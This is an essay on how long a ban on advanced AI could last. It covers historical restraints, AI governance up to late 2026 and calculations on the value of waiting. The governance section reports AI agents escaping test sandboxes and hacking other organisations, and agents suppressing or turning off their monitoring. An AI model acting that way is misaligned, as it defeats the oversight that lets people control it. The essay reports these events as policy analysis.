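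Old constitutions are somewhat less likely to end in a given year than young ones. *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), quoting the same researchers' later book *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the yearly risk of ending at 27 in 1,000 at its peak, around age 15, and at 20 in 1,000 by age 50. According to the book's summary, only half of constitutions last more than 19 years. That would require an average yearly risk of about 36 in 1,000, so the peak figure looks too low. If the risk stayed at 20 in 1,000 after age 50, about 7% of constitutions would reach age 100 and 1% would reach 200.

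Norway's constitution of 1814 is one of the few that have lasted two centuries. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports that Ginsburg and Melton credit its survival to how easily Norwegians can change it. In the wider data, constitutions that were fairly easy to amend had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for those that were fairly hard to amend.

A constitution that survives by changing does not protect any particular clause, which is a problem for anyone who wants to write a permanent ban. The American constitution is still in force, but its ban on making and selling alcohol lasted less than 14 years. Its ban on slavery, however, has lasted since 1865, although slavery had been extremely profitable and it took a civil war to end it. Laws can also outlive constitutions. France still uses its civil code of 1804, much amended, after more than ten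 constitutions. The lifespan of constitutions is therefore only a rough guide to how long a popular and useful rule could last.

### How long international organisations last

A worldwide ban would also need an international body to watch for violations. Governments founded 561 intergovernmental organisations between 1815 and 2005, and 218 of them, or 39%, had ceased to exist by 2015. This count covers organisations with at least three member states and a permanent office. An organisation counts as having ceased to exist if its members closed it, merged it with another or replaced it, or if it did nothing for ten years. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra et al., 2023) cites a similar figure from another dataset, 200 out of 534.

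The organisations that no longer existed had lasted only 23 years on average, but most of the 561 were still operating, so 23 years is not the life expectancy of a new one. Of the 24 founded before 1900, 11 were still operating in 2015. If organisations continued to disappear at that rate, roughly three in ten would last 200 years. The commission that governs shipping on the Rhine, founded in 1815, has already lasted that long.

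Many international organisations died when relations between states broke down. About 29% of existing organisations died during the 1940s, compared with 5% during the 1980s. The European commission for the lower Danube had its own ships, police and courts, and it survived the First World War, but it ended in 1939 as the balance of power in the region changed. Security organisations were the most likely to end without a successor, and technical and scientific ones were among the safest. An agency enforcing a ban on AI would be partly a security organisation and partly a technical one. It would probably last longer if it had members all over the world, since global organisations died much less often than regional ones.

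Nearly half of the organisations that ceased to exist passed their work on to a successor or merged with another body. But the handover can take years. The League of Nations had lost most of its influence by the time the Second World War began, and governments did not create the United Nations until 1945. A gap that long does little harm to an agreement on postal rates, but it could give a country enough time to build a technology that the old organisation was supposed to prevent.

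### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

The most famous example of a country giving up a powerful technology is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1868. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, argued that the Japanese had guns at least as good as Europe's but turned away from them in 1637 and went back to the sword. In his account, they did without guns for over 200 years, until Commodore Matthew Perry's American warships arrived in 1853. Kirkus Reviews summarised the book in 1979 as evidence that people can turn back the clock.

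Historians of Japan have largely rejected this story. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) collects their evidence, much of it from gun registers. Villagers in part of one domain (a regional lord's territory) owned 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In another domain, villagers had more than 1,000 guns in 1687, while the samurai had 200. Villagers used their guns mainly to hunt and to scare wild boar and deer away from crops.

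Perrin was right that the government restricted guns. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) describes how it tried to concentrate gunmaking in one town, where gunsmiths needed permission for their orders and received a stipend even if they made nothing. In Sakai, another centre of the trade, output fell from 3,883 guns in 1653 to about 500 a year, or possibly far fewer, by 1700. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (lupusyonderboy, 2021) quotes the scholar Alexander Astroth, who agrees with Perrin that the government deliberately ended production and innovation, rather than guns simply becoming irrelevant in peacetime.

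People in Japan did keep to a different restraint for roughly two centuries. They owned guns but rarely shot at one another. In 1610 the government threatened to kill everyone in any village that used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water. Villages decided who could be trusted with a gun, and their lords kept the gun registers. Protesters sometimes took guns to uprisings, but fired them as signals. Lords generally did not shoot at protesters either, partly because they feared losing legitimacy.

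The restraint was easy for the rulers to maintain while no foreign power attacked and the domains were at peace with one another. They only had to pay idle gunsmiths and make do with old weapons. The restraint weakened in the nineteenth century, when armed gangs spread and villagers formed patrols to fight them. After Perry's arrival, the shogunate and its rivals hurried to buy modern weapons, and an alliance of domains overthrew the shogunate in 1868.

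### The crossbow and the sea

In 1139 the Second Lateran Council, a meeting of bishops in Rome, forbade the use of archers and crossbowmen against Christians. Popular accounts often mention only the crossbow. The penalty was anathema, or expulsion from the church, and only the church was responsible for enforcing it. Rulers were often at war, and a king who obeyed risked facing an enemy's archers without any of his own.

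Few rulers seem to have taken that risk, and armies ignored the ban from the start. *Zakaz używania łuku i kuszy w średniowiecznej myśli Kościoła katolickiego o wojnie*, a Polish study of the church's thinking about war, concludes that the ban apparently had little effect. There is only poor evidence for the popular story that Conrad III of Germany kept crossbows out of his army for 13 years. Richard I of England and Philip II of France both employed many crossbowmen, and Richard died of a crossbow wound in 1199.

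China's Ming dynasty had far more power to enforce its limits on seafaring. In 1371 its first emperor forbade his subjects to go abroad without permission, build ocean-going ships or trade privately with foreigners. Offenders could be executed and their families banished (Zurndorfer 2016, *Oceans of History, Seas of Change*). Foreign trade was supposed to go through official missions that brought tribute to the emperor. The government could still exempt itself, and in the early fifteenth century it sent huge fleets as far as East Africa.

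The restrictions lasted for almost 200 years, but many traders got around them. Some settled in South-East Asia and traded from there. Others hid private cargo among the tribute from the Ryukyu Islands, between Japan and Taiwan. By the early sixteenth century smuggling had almost entirely replaced the tribute trade. According to *Isolation, Neglect, and Decay* (2019), the Jiajing emperor responded in 1525 by closing the entire coast.

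Stricter enforcement made piracy worse. From 1550 to 1567 pirate attacks rose most sharply in coastal districts suited to making silk, where legal trade would have been most profitable. The government lost customs revenue, had to pay for coastal defence, and relied on local officials who often had reasons to ignore illegal trade. When the emperor died in 1567, his successor's government let licensed merchants trade overseas from a port in Fujian. The ban had lasted through 11 changes of emperor, but for much of that time it mainly determined who traded and how.

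### Modern restraints in biology

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Some feared they might accidentally create a new germ, perhaps one that caused cancer. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments. About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, the following February and agreed to replace the pause with safety rules. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and bacteria weakened so that they could not survive outside the lab. Scientists would put off the most dangerous experiments.

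The pause had lasted about seven months, and researchers seem to have respected it. The American government turned the Asilomar principles into formal guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within three years. By the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval, and in 1982 regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria. Scientists had strong professional and commercial reasons to want looser rules, but they had also tested whether the weakened bacteria could spread, and years of work had produced no known outbreak. Ending a rule because the danger was smaller than people feared is a success for governance, although a society might also relax its rules after a run of good luck.

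The restraint on human cloning has lasted longer. After British scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep, dozens of countries banned cloning to produce babies. The United Nations could agree only on a non-binding declaration in 2005, and the United States still has no federal law that specifically bans the practice. Even so, nobody has produced convincing evidence of a cloned child. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and Chinese scientists implanted embryos in 21 surrogate mothers to produce two cloned monkeys in 2017. Cloning a person would be dangerous for the child and would give a country no obvious advantage over its rivals.

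A single scientist broke the restraint on heritable gene editing, which changes DNA that children can pass on. In November 2018 He Jiankui announced in China the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China then made it a crime to implant edited embryos. The United States relies on a budget clause that stops regulators from considering trials of heritable editing, and Congress has to renew that clause every year. Commercial interest has since grown. In 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, announced it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe.

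Scientists have also asked their colleagues not to build mirror life. The molecules of living things come in left-handed or right-handed forms, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms from all known life. Its molecules might be so unfamiliar that immune systems and natural predators could not stop it. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror cells, called for the research to stop unless someone could show it was safe. They thought building a mirror bacterium would take at least a decade. In 2025 a UNESCO committee on bioethics recommended a worldwide moratorium. At the end of 2026 there is still no treaty against mirror life, and the restraint depends mostly on scientists and their funders. The warning came before anyone had a product to sell, which is promising, but two years is far too short to show whether the restraint will last.

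The research group AI Impacts has collected other cases in which people held back from a technology despite having a reason to pursue it. Its examples include nuclear power, releasing particles into the atmosphere to cool the planet, and vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills hundreds of thousands of people a year. American regulators effectively blocked these vaccines from 1979 until the mid-2000s, after one seemed to cause rheumatic fever in an early trial. These cases show that people don't always build what is profitable or useful, and that an unwise restraint can last for decades.

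### When institutions forget

A rule can stay in force while people forget why it works. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind tried six remedies on 12 sailors with scurvy, and the two who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. The Royal Navy began to issue lemon juice regularly in 1795, and scurvy almost disappeared from its ships. In the 1860s the navy switched to limes from British colonies in the Caribbean. Lime juice contains much less vitamin C than lemon juice, and the navy's processing and storage destroyed much of that.

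For years nobody noticed that lime juice didn't reliably prevent scurvy, because steamships had made voyages so short that sailors reached fresh food before they fell ill. Then scurvy struck a British Arctic expedition in 1875–76, even though it carried lime juice. Many doctors concluded that citrus juice had never been the real cure, and some blamed tainted meat. Robert Falcon Scott's men developed scurvy in Antarctica in 1902, more than a century after the navy had solved the problem. Scientists identified vitamin C only around 1930.

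The United States lost the knowledge needed to make a secret material, code-named Fogbank, for its nuclear weapons. A factory in Tennessee produced it until 1989. When the government decided in 2000 to refurbish the warheads that used it, the factory had closed, few experienced workers remained, and their records were incomplete. Engineers built a new plant and followed the old process, but the material didn't work properly. They eventually discovered that the original ingredients had contained an essential impurity, which modern purification removed. The first workers had not known that the material depended on it. The problem cost $69 million and delayed the programme by at least a year.

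Both failures happened when nobody needed the knowledge and nothing tested whether it still worked. A long, successful ban on AI would create the same conditions for the agency that enforced it. Forgetting could also help a ban, because engineers would lose practical skills in building advanced AI. But a government that wanted those skills back could start from published research, and the United States relearned how to make Fogbank within a decade.

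### The size of the prize

The table compares how long these restraints held with who stood to gain by breaking them.

| Restraint | How long it held | Who could gain by breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting at people in Tokugawa Japan | About 200 years, with few exceptions | Rebels and outlaws |
| Private overseas trade in Ming China | 196 years, with widespread smuggling | Merchants and local officials |
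| Archers and crossbowmen against Christians | Hardly at all | Any ruler at war |
| Some experiments with recombinant DNA | Seven months, then looser rules | Scientists and drug companies |
| Cloning babies | 29 years so far | A few would-be parents |
| Heritable gene editing | Until 2018 | Ambitious scientists and fertility companies |

These are famous cases, so survivorship bias probably makes restraint look easier than it is. In the most durable cases, breaking the rule brought little advantage, or the people who would have gained were weak. The rule also served those who enforced it. Japanese lords and villagers both wanted to avoid massacres, and most scientists did not want a scandal over cloned babies. Japan's rule was also narrow, since it left people free to use guns on their farms.

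Ming China gave up the most potential wealth of any case in the table, but private traders took much of it anyway. The ban on archers is the only one that required rival rulers to give up an important military advantage, and it failed almost immediately. Modern arms treaties have worked better, though mostly for weapons with few civilian uses. Advanced AI could make a country both richer and militarily stronger, and no restraint in the table had to keep several competing states from a technology that offered both.

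Japan's rulers could manage with old guns as long as foreign powers left the country alone. The government that had kept the peace fell 15 years after American warships showed how far behind Japan was.

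## How well is AI governed today?

A later world only has to handle advanced AI better than today's governments would. Today's governments have acted faster on AI than earlier ones did on asbestos or leaded petrol. By December 2026 the European Union, California and New York had passed laws aimed at the developers of the most capable AI systems, and California had taken one of those developers to court. But nobody has a reliable way to tell whether such a system is safe, regulators depend heavily on what companies tell them, and no treaty limits how capable a system may be.

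Much of the evidence comes from the response to one accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, in what it believed was an isolated environment. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed days later that its own models had broken into three other organisations during tests. Like the crashes that made flying safer, these failures were visible and survivable, so they are a fair test of whether governments can learn from AI accidents.

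### Detection

In 2023 Britain set up a government institute to test leading AI models. On 29 November 2026 the heads of this AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their statement that there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently behave as its developers intend. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. Today's evaluators are therefore roughly where American boiler inspectors were in 1838, before they had the pressure test, although today's evaluators know what they lack.

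The European Union's AI Office gained the power to demand documents, request access to models and evaluate them on 2 August 2026. Its evaluation unit had 36 people that week, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a scientific adviser to support testing (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

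Laws on reporting AI accidents have large gaps. Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the law may not have required the report, which OpenAI sent to the European Commission. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. But a loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or injury, so a developer might not have to report an agent that only breaks into computers. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours.

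Companies also know about many more failures than the public does. California alleges that OpenAI told state officials it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to describe all of the incidents in detail (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). No reporting system for AI covers near misses as broadly as aviation's does.

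Outside reviewers fill part of the gap. In October 2026 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. That reason will disappear as the models improve. METR put much less weight on the company's safeguards, and material that Anthropic had withheld from the public led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. The review shows that companies sometimes let outsiders find their weaknesses, though SB 53 does not require them to.

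### Decision

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, during negotiations and published the final law in July 2024. In May 2026 they postponed parts of it. The table compares the original timetable with the revised dates in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service has since updated.

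| Rules | Original start | Revised start |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses of AI | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties of developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for those developers | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products with their own safety rules, such as toys | August 2027 | August 2028 |

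The delay was partly because the technical standards were not ready. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard in October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels only gained time. She thinks the law's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, so stricter enforcement would not satisfy her either.

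The postponement matters less for the most dangerous systems, because the rules for their developers started on time. These developers must address risks including loss of control, cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. But the Commission has not yet requested formal standards for general-purpose models. It points companies to a code of practice instead, and following the code does not give them the legal presumption that they comply.

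In the United States, where most of the leading companies are based, Congress has not passed a comparable law. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives published a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026) reports that members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September. But only one of them, a weak measure on electricity costs, could plausibly pass before the November elections, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

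Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to remain but thinks the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Any bill will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, welcomes this obstacle because he favours light regulation. The elections have improved the chances of a federal law, but a compromise that replaced the states' rules with weaker ones would leave the country less protected than it is now.

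### Enforcement

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, less than four months after the company disclosed the break-in. He had already opened an investigation and served a subpoena, which his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The suit alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public, according to his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found. No court has yet ruled on the case.

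Bonta relies on California's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it works and give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 alleged losses of control counted as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could reach a far larger sum by counting violations differently, for example by the number of customers misled. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. An order to change its practices would probably affect OpenAI more than any of these penalties.

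European penalties are much larger. The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with sales of €20 billion could owe €600 million. In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

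Officials moved towards these powers gradually. By 31 July they were talking to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. One question was whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

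The AI Act may not give the Commission power to act on the July incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told reporters that this exemption covers the incidents. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) treats the question as open. If the lawyers are right, Europe can punish a company for selling a dangerous model but not for losing control of one in its laboratory. That would be a serious gap, because AI might do its worst damage before anyone sells it.

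### Correction

After the accident in July, OpenAI published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying and disclosing similar behaviour. Outside testers had found that the company was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. By October, OpenAI said it was monitoring every such run and every evaluation of its most capable models. The accident therefore led to a specific repair within three months, less time than Boeing took to return the 737 MAX to service.

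Some of the news since then has been worse. In early October OpenAI reported that its internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Boone takes both points from the lawsuit, where they are used against the company. Both disclosures also show that OpenAI was looking for faults in its repairs and publishing what it found.

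Governments have changed less. The EU is enlarging its AI Office, and a group of American states has demanded more information from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. But the European exemption for testing was still in place in the autumn. The United States has no AI counterpart to the federal board that investigates plane crashes, and OpenAI chose who would write the independent report on its own accident.

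Five months is too short to conclude that governments won't correct the law. Congress took 21 months to pass reforms after the second 737 MAX crash. It should be clear by about 2028 whether lawmakers will close the gaps exposed in July, and by then the companies will be testing much stronger models.

### Coordination

The United States and China, which between them have most of the leading AI companies, held their first official talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 the American government announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must be involved in any military decision made with AI. Neither government put that agreement in a written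 statement.

China is also tightening its export controls. Draft rules published on 16 October would restrict the export of 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters. The commerce ministry says one aim is to prevent misuse. The draft exempts technology that is already public and does not restrict foreigners' use of Chinese models through a website or app. Like American limits on selling advanced chips to China, the rules mainly restrict who may have the technology and do not limit what anyone may build at home. They could still be useful to a future treaty, because a government that registers exports learns who has the technology.

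Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham called for countries to accept that humans must always remain in control of AI. His proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will promote it in 2027 while it chairs the G20, a group of large economies. Burnham also warned that AI that improves itself "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (CNA, 2026).

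Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham plans to seek this agreement before introducing a British AI law. If the talks drag on, Britain could have neither. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) stresses that the plan needs both the United States and China. The G20 cannot enforce its declarations, and a principle as general as human control is easy to sign because each country can decide what it means. The Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit how powerful a system may be. Nobody inspects another country's AI laboratories as American and Soviet officers once inspected each other's missile bases.

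### Fast by historical standards, slow by AI's

One argument for optimism is that some AI rules came early. The United States took decades to pass its first national rules on steamboat boilers and leaded petrol. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, almost a year before the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company. Among the earlier cases, only the rules protecting the ozone layer also came before visible damage.

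How quickly the first AI rules came depends on the starting date. They took 65 years if we count from 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people might lose control of machines pursuing the wrong purpose. Counting from the early 2020s seems fairer, because there was little to regulate in 1960. A more serious problem is that first rules often fail, as the steamboat law of 1838 did, and AI does not yet have an equivalent of the stronger steamboat law of 1852.

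On the pessimistic reading, a lag of a few years is too long for this technology. The AI Act will have taken more than seven years from proposal to full effect. Steamboat boilers changed fairly little in seven years, so a law based on old explosions still suited new boilers. AI companies replace their best models at least once a year, so a law that took five years would be written for models at least five generations old. The companies also increasingly use AI to develop the new models. Faisal reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at roughly twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding shares.

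Both readings are accurate, but the second matters more for advanced AI. Governments have decided on rules unusually early and have started to enforce them, but their main weaknesses are detection and coordination. Europe has the most complete law but few of the leading companies, while the two countries with the most capable developers have no binding agreement with each other. Today's governance is therefore a fairly low standard for a later world to beat, and it would be lower still if the most dangerous system appeared before current laws had time to improve.

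### What could be lost, and what could improve

Regulators now know whom to question because only a handful of companies can build the most capable models. That advantage may not last, because as chips and training methods improve, more companies, and eventually small groups, could build models as capable as today's best.

The supply of chips is also concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. Governments that wanted to count the world's large AI computers could start with those companies' customers. China is trying hard to build its own supply, and other countries may follow over the next few decades. A well-enforced ban could slow this spread by controlling new factories, but the controls would have to last as long as the ban.

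The United States and China get along well enough to have set up an incident channel, but relations could worsen quickly. The end of nuclear inspections in 2020 showed that a working system is of little use once one side stops cooperating.

Other features of today's position could improve a great deal. Researchers might find a test that works as well for AI as the water-pressure test did for boilers. Legislators could extend the rules to models still being tested, require outside reviews and create an independent accident investigator. Regulators could hire more specialists, and the Shenzhen talks could lead to a treaty with inspections. Nobody can schedule the scientific breakthrough, but governments could make most of the other changes within five or ten years if they wanted to. Today's advantages would probably erode over several decades, so a government that used a short delay well could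 achieve much of this improvement while there were still only a few companies and chip factories to watch.

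## How much would governance have to improve to justify a long wait?

The case for a 200-year delay, unlike the case for a short one, depends on governance improving over the long run. During the delay, a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could end civilisation before anyone benefits from better governance, so the improvement has to be large enough to make up for that risk. A short calculation gives the required size, although some of its inputs are little better than guesses.

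### The break-even rule

Let S(t) be the chance that civilisation avoids every other catastrophe for t years, and let p(t) be the chance that AI goes well if someone builds it then. A society that waits has to survive and then succeed, so its overall chance is S(t) × p(t). A society that builds AI today has a chance of p(0). Waiting is better when

S(t) × p(t) > p(0), which means p(t) > p(0) / S(t)

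This rule treats all good outcomes as equally valuable and all failures as worthless. It also ignores how well people live during the wait.

Participants in the online exchange about long delays suggested a background risk of 1% to 3% per decade. If the risk stays constant, the chance of surviving 200 years is 82% (0.99^20) at the lower figure and 54% (0.97^20) at the higher one. The last two columns of the table show how high p has to be after the wait.

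| Wait | Background risk per decade | Chance of surviving | If p is 50% today | If p is 80% today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1% | 98% | 51% | 82% |
| 20 years | 3% | 94% | 53% | 85% |
| 50 years | 1% | 95% | 53% | 84% |
| 50 years | 3% | 86% | 58% | 93% |
| 200 years | 1% | 82% | 61% | 98% |
| 200 years | 3% | 54% | 92% | Impossible |
| 1,000 years | 1% | 37% | Impossible | Impossible |

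A small improvement in governance would justify a 20-year wait, but a 200-year wait would require a substantial improvement at the lower risk and near-certain success at the higher one. If p is 50% today, even certain success would justify waiting at most about 690 years at the lower risk and 230 at the higher.

A long wait is much easier to justify for people who are very pessimistic about AI. Someone who thinks AI built today has a 5% chance of going well needs that chance to reach only 6% or 9% after 200 years. Much of the disagreement about long delays is therefore about how dangerous AI is now, and people who agree completely about history can still disagree about that.

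### How large is the background risk?

In this simple version of the rule, S(t) should count only catastrophes that permanently rule out a good future. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) reports that Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put that risk at about 1 in 1,000 per century each for nuclear war and climate change. Natural disasters are a smaller threat. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 870,000 per year.

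Most of the risk in Ord's book comes from newer technologies. He put engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 over the century and added allowances for other inventions, including unforeseen ones. Everything except AI comes to roughly 9% per century, or a little under 0.1% a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use nearly the same rate, 0.1% a year, in a simulation. They took it from Nicholas Stern's review of the economics of climate change, where it was an assumption.

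Some forecasters are far less worried. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave a median estimate of 1% for human extinction by 2100 from all causes, including AI. Specialists in the various risks gave 6%.

| Estimate | Approximate risk per decade | What p must reach after 200 years, if it is 50% today |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, nuclear war, environmental damage and natural causes | 0.03% | 50.3% |
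| Skilled forecasters, all causes | 0.1% | 51% |
| Specialists, all causes | 0.8% | 59% |
| Ord, everything except AI | 0.9% | 60% |
| Higher figure from the online exchange | 3% | 92% |

These figures are not strictly comparable, because the tournament's are for extinction and Ord's also includes a permanent collapse. Projecting any of them 200 years ahead adds more guesswork. Even so, the required improvement ranges from trivial to enormous, mostly because people disagree about how dangerous technologies such as engineered microbes are, and these have caused few disasters to learn from.

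### When to stop waiting

A 200-year wait can be better than building AI today and still be worse than a 50-year wait. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarises a 2021 model by Damon Binder for finding the best time to build. If h is the yearly background risk, one more year of waiting reduces S by a fraction h and raises p by a fraction p′/p, where p′ is the yearly gain in p. Waiting helps while p′/p exceeds h, and the best time is when the two are equal.

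*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* guesses that AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that research would cut this by about one percentage point a year. At that pace, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from AI would reach 100% after 50 years, growing by at least 1% of its current value each year until then. A background risk of 0.1% or 0.3% a year is much smaller than that gain, so society should wait the full 50 years and then build. The overall chance of success would be 95% with the lower background risk and 86% with the higher. Waiting another 150 years would not make AI any safer, and would reduce the overall chance to 82% or 54%.

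Progress may instead slow as researchers run out of easy problems. Suppose the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by a constant proportion r each year. The best time to stop waiting is when that risk has dropped to h / (r + h).

| Yearly fall in AI risk (r) | Best wait if h is 0.1% | AI risk left | Best wait if h is 0.3% | AI risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39 years | 1% | 28 years | 3% |
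| 3% | 91 years | 3% | 57 years | 9% |
| 1% | 170 years | 9% | 77 years | 23% |
| 0.3% | 231 years | 25% | None | 50% |
| 0.1% | None | 50% | None | 50% |

The best wait is longest when governance improves slowly but steadily for a century or more. Faster progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary, and very slow progress doesn't justify the risk of waiting. Even then, whatever the rate of improvement r, the best wait is never longer than about 230 years when the background risk h is 0.1%, or 77 years when it is 0.3%. A wait of several centuries would require a lower background risk, a worse starting point, or progress that speeds up later.

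The formula may also help explain why a government might build AI sooner than would be best for humanity. If the government fears a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed in a war, it may use that figure for h. With AI risk falling by a tenth each year, the government would stop waiting when the risk reached 9%, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk reached 1%.

### If governance declines or civilisation collapses

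In all these examples, p rises. If it fell from 50% to 45% over 200 years, with a background risk of 1% per decade, the overall chance of success would be 37%. Since nobody knows whether governance will get better or worse, p(t) has to be an average over both kinds of future.

A modest change in the expected trend of governance can reverse the decision about whether to wait. In the earlier example of steady average improvement, governance had a 76% chance of being better after 200 years. Suppose AI then has a 70% chance of going well if governance has improved and a 35% chance if it has declined. The average is 62%, just above the 61% needed to justify waiting. If governance is instead on a plateau, improvement and decline are about equally likely, and the average is only 52.5%. The overall chance of AI going well after the wait would then be 43%, compared with 50% for building today.

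A society could reduce this danger by agreeing to end the wait early if its governance began to slip. But it would have to recognise the decline while it could still make the decision competently.

Many catastrophes would leave survivors who could rebuild. Let R be the chance that civilisation collapses during the wait and later recovers, and let q be the chance that the recovered civilisation handles AI well. Waiting is then better when

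S(t) × p(t) + R × q > p(0)

The table shows what p, starting from 50%, must reach after 200 years if the background risk consists of collapses and civilisation recovers from three-quarters of them.

| Risk of collapse per decade | No recovery | Recovery, with q at 50% | Recovery, with q at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 53% | 58% |
| 3% | 92% | 60% | 79% |

If societies can recover from a collapse, a long wait is much easier to justify, but less so if the successor states race one another to build AI. Past collapses give some grounds for hope, since people eventually rebuilt large states in most of the affected regions. None of those collapses was global, though, so rebuilders could usually learn from neighbours or trade with them.

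### If only people alive today count

Bostrom's own paper takes a person-affecting standpoint, which means judging a decision by its effects on people who already exist. From that standpoint, he argues, building superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If AI gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Building it immediately increases average life expectancy if

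(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that AI kills everyone. The inequality holds for any x below about 97%. That striking figure depends heavily on the assumed 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

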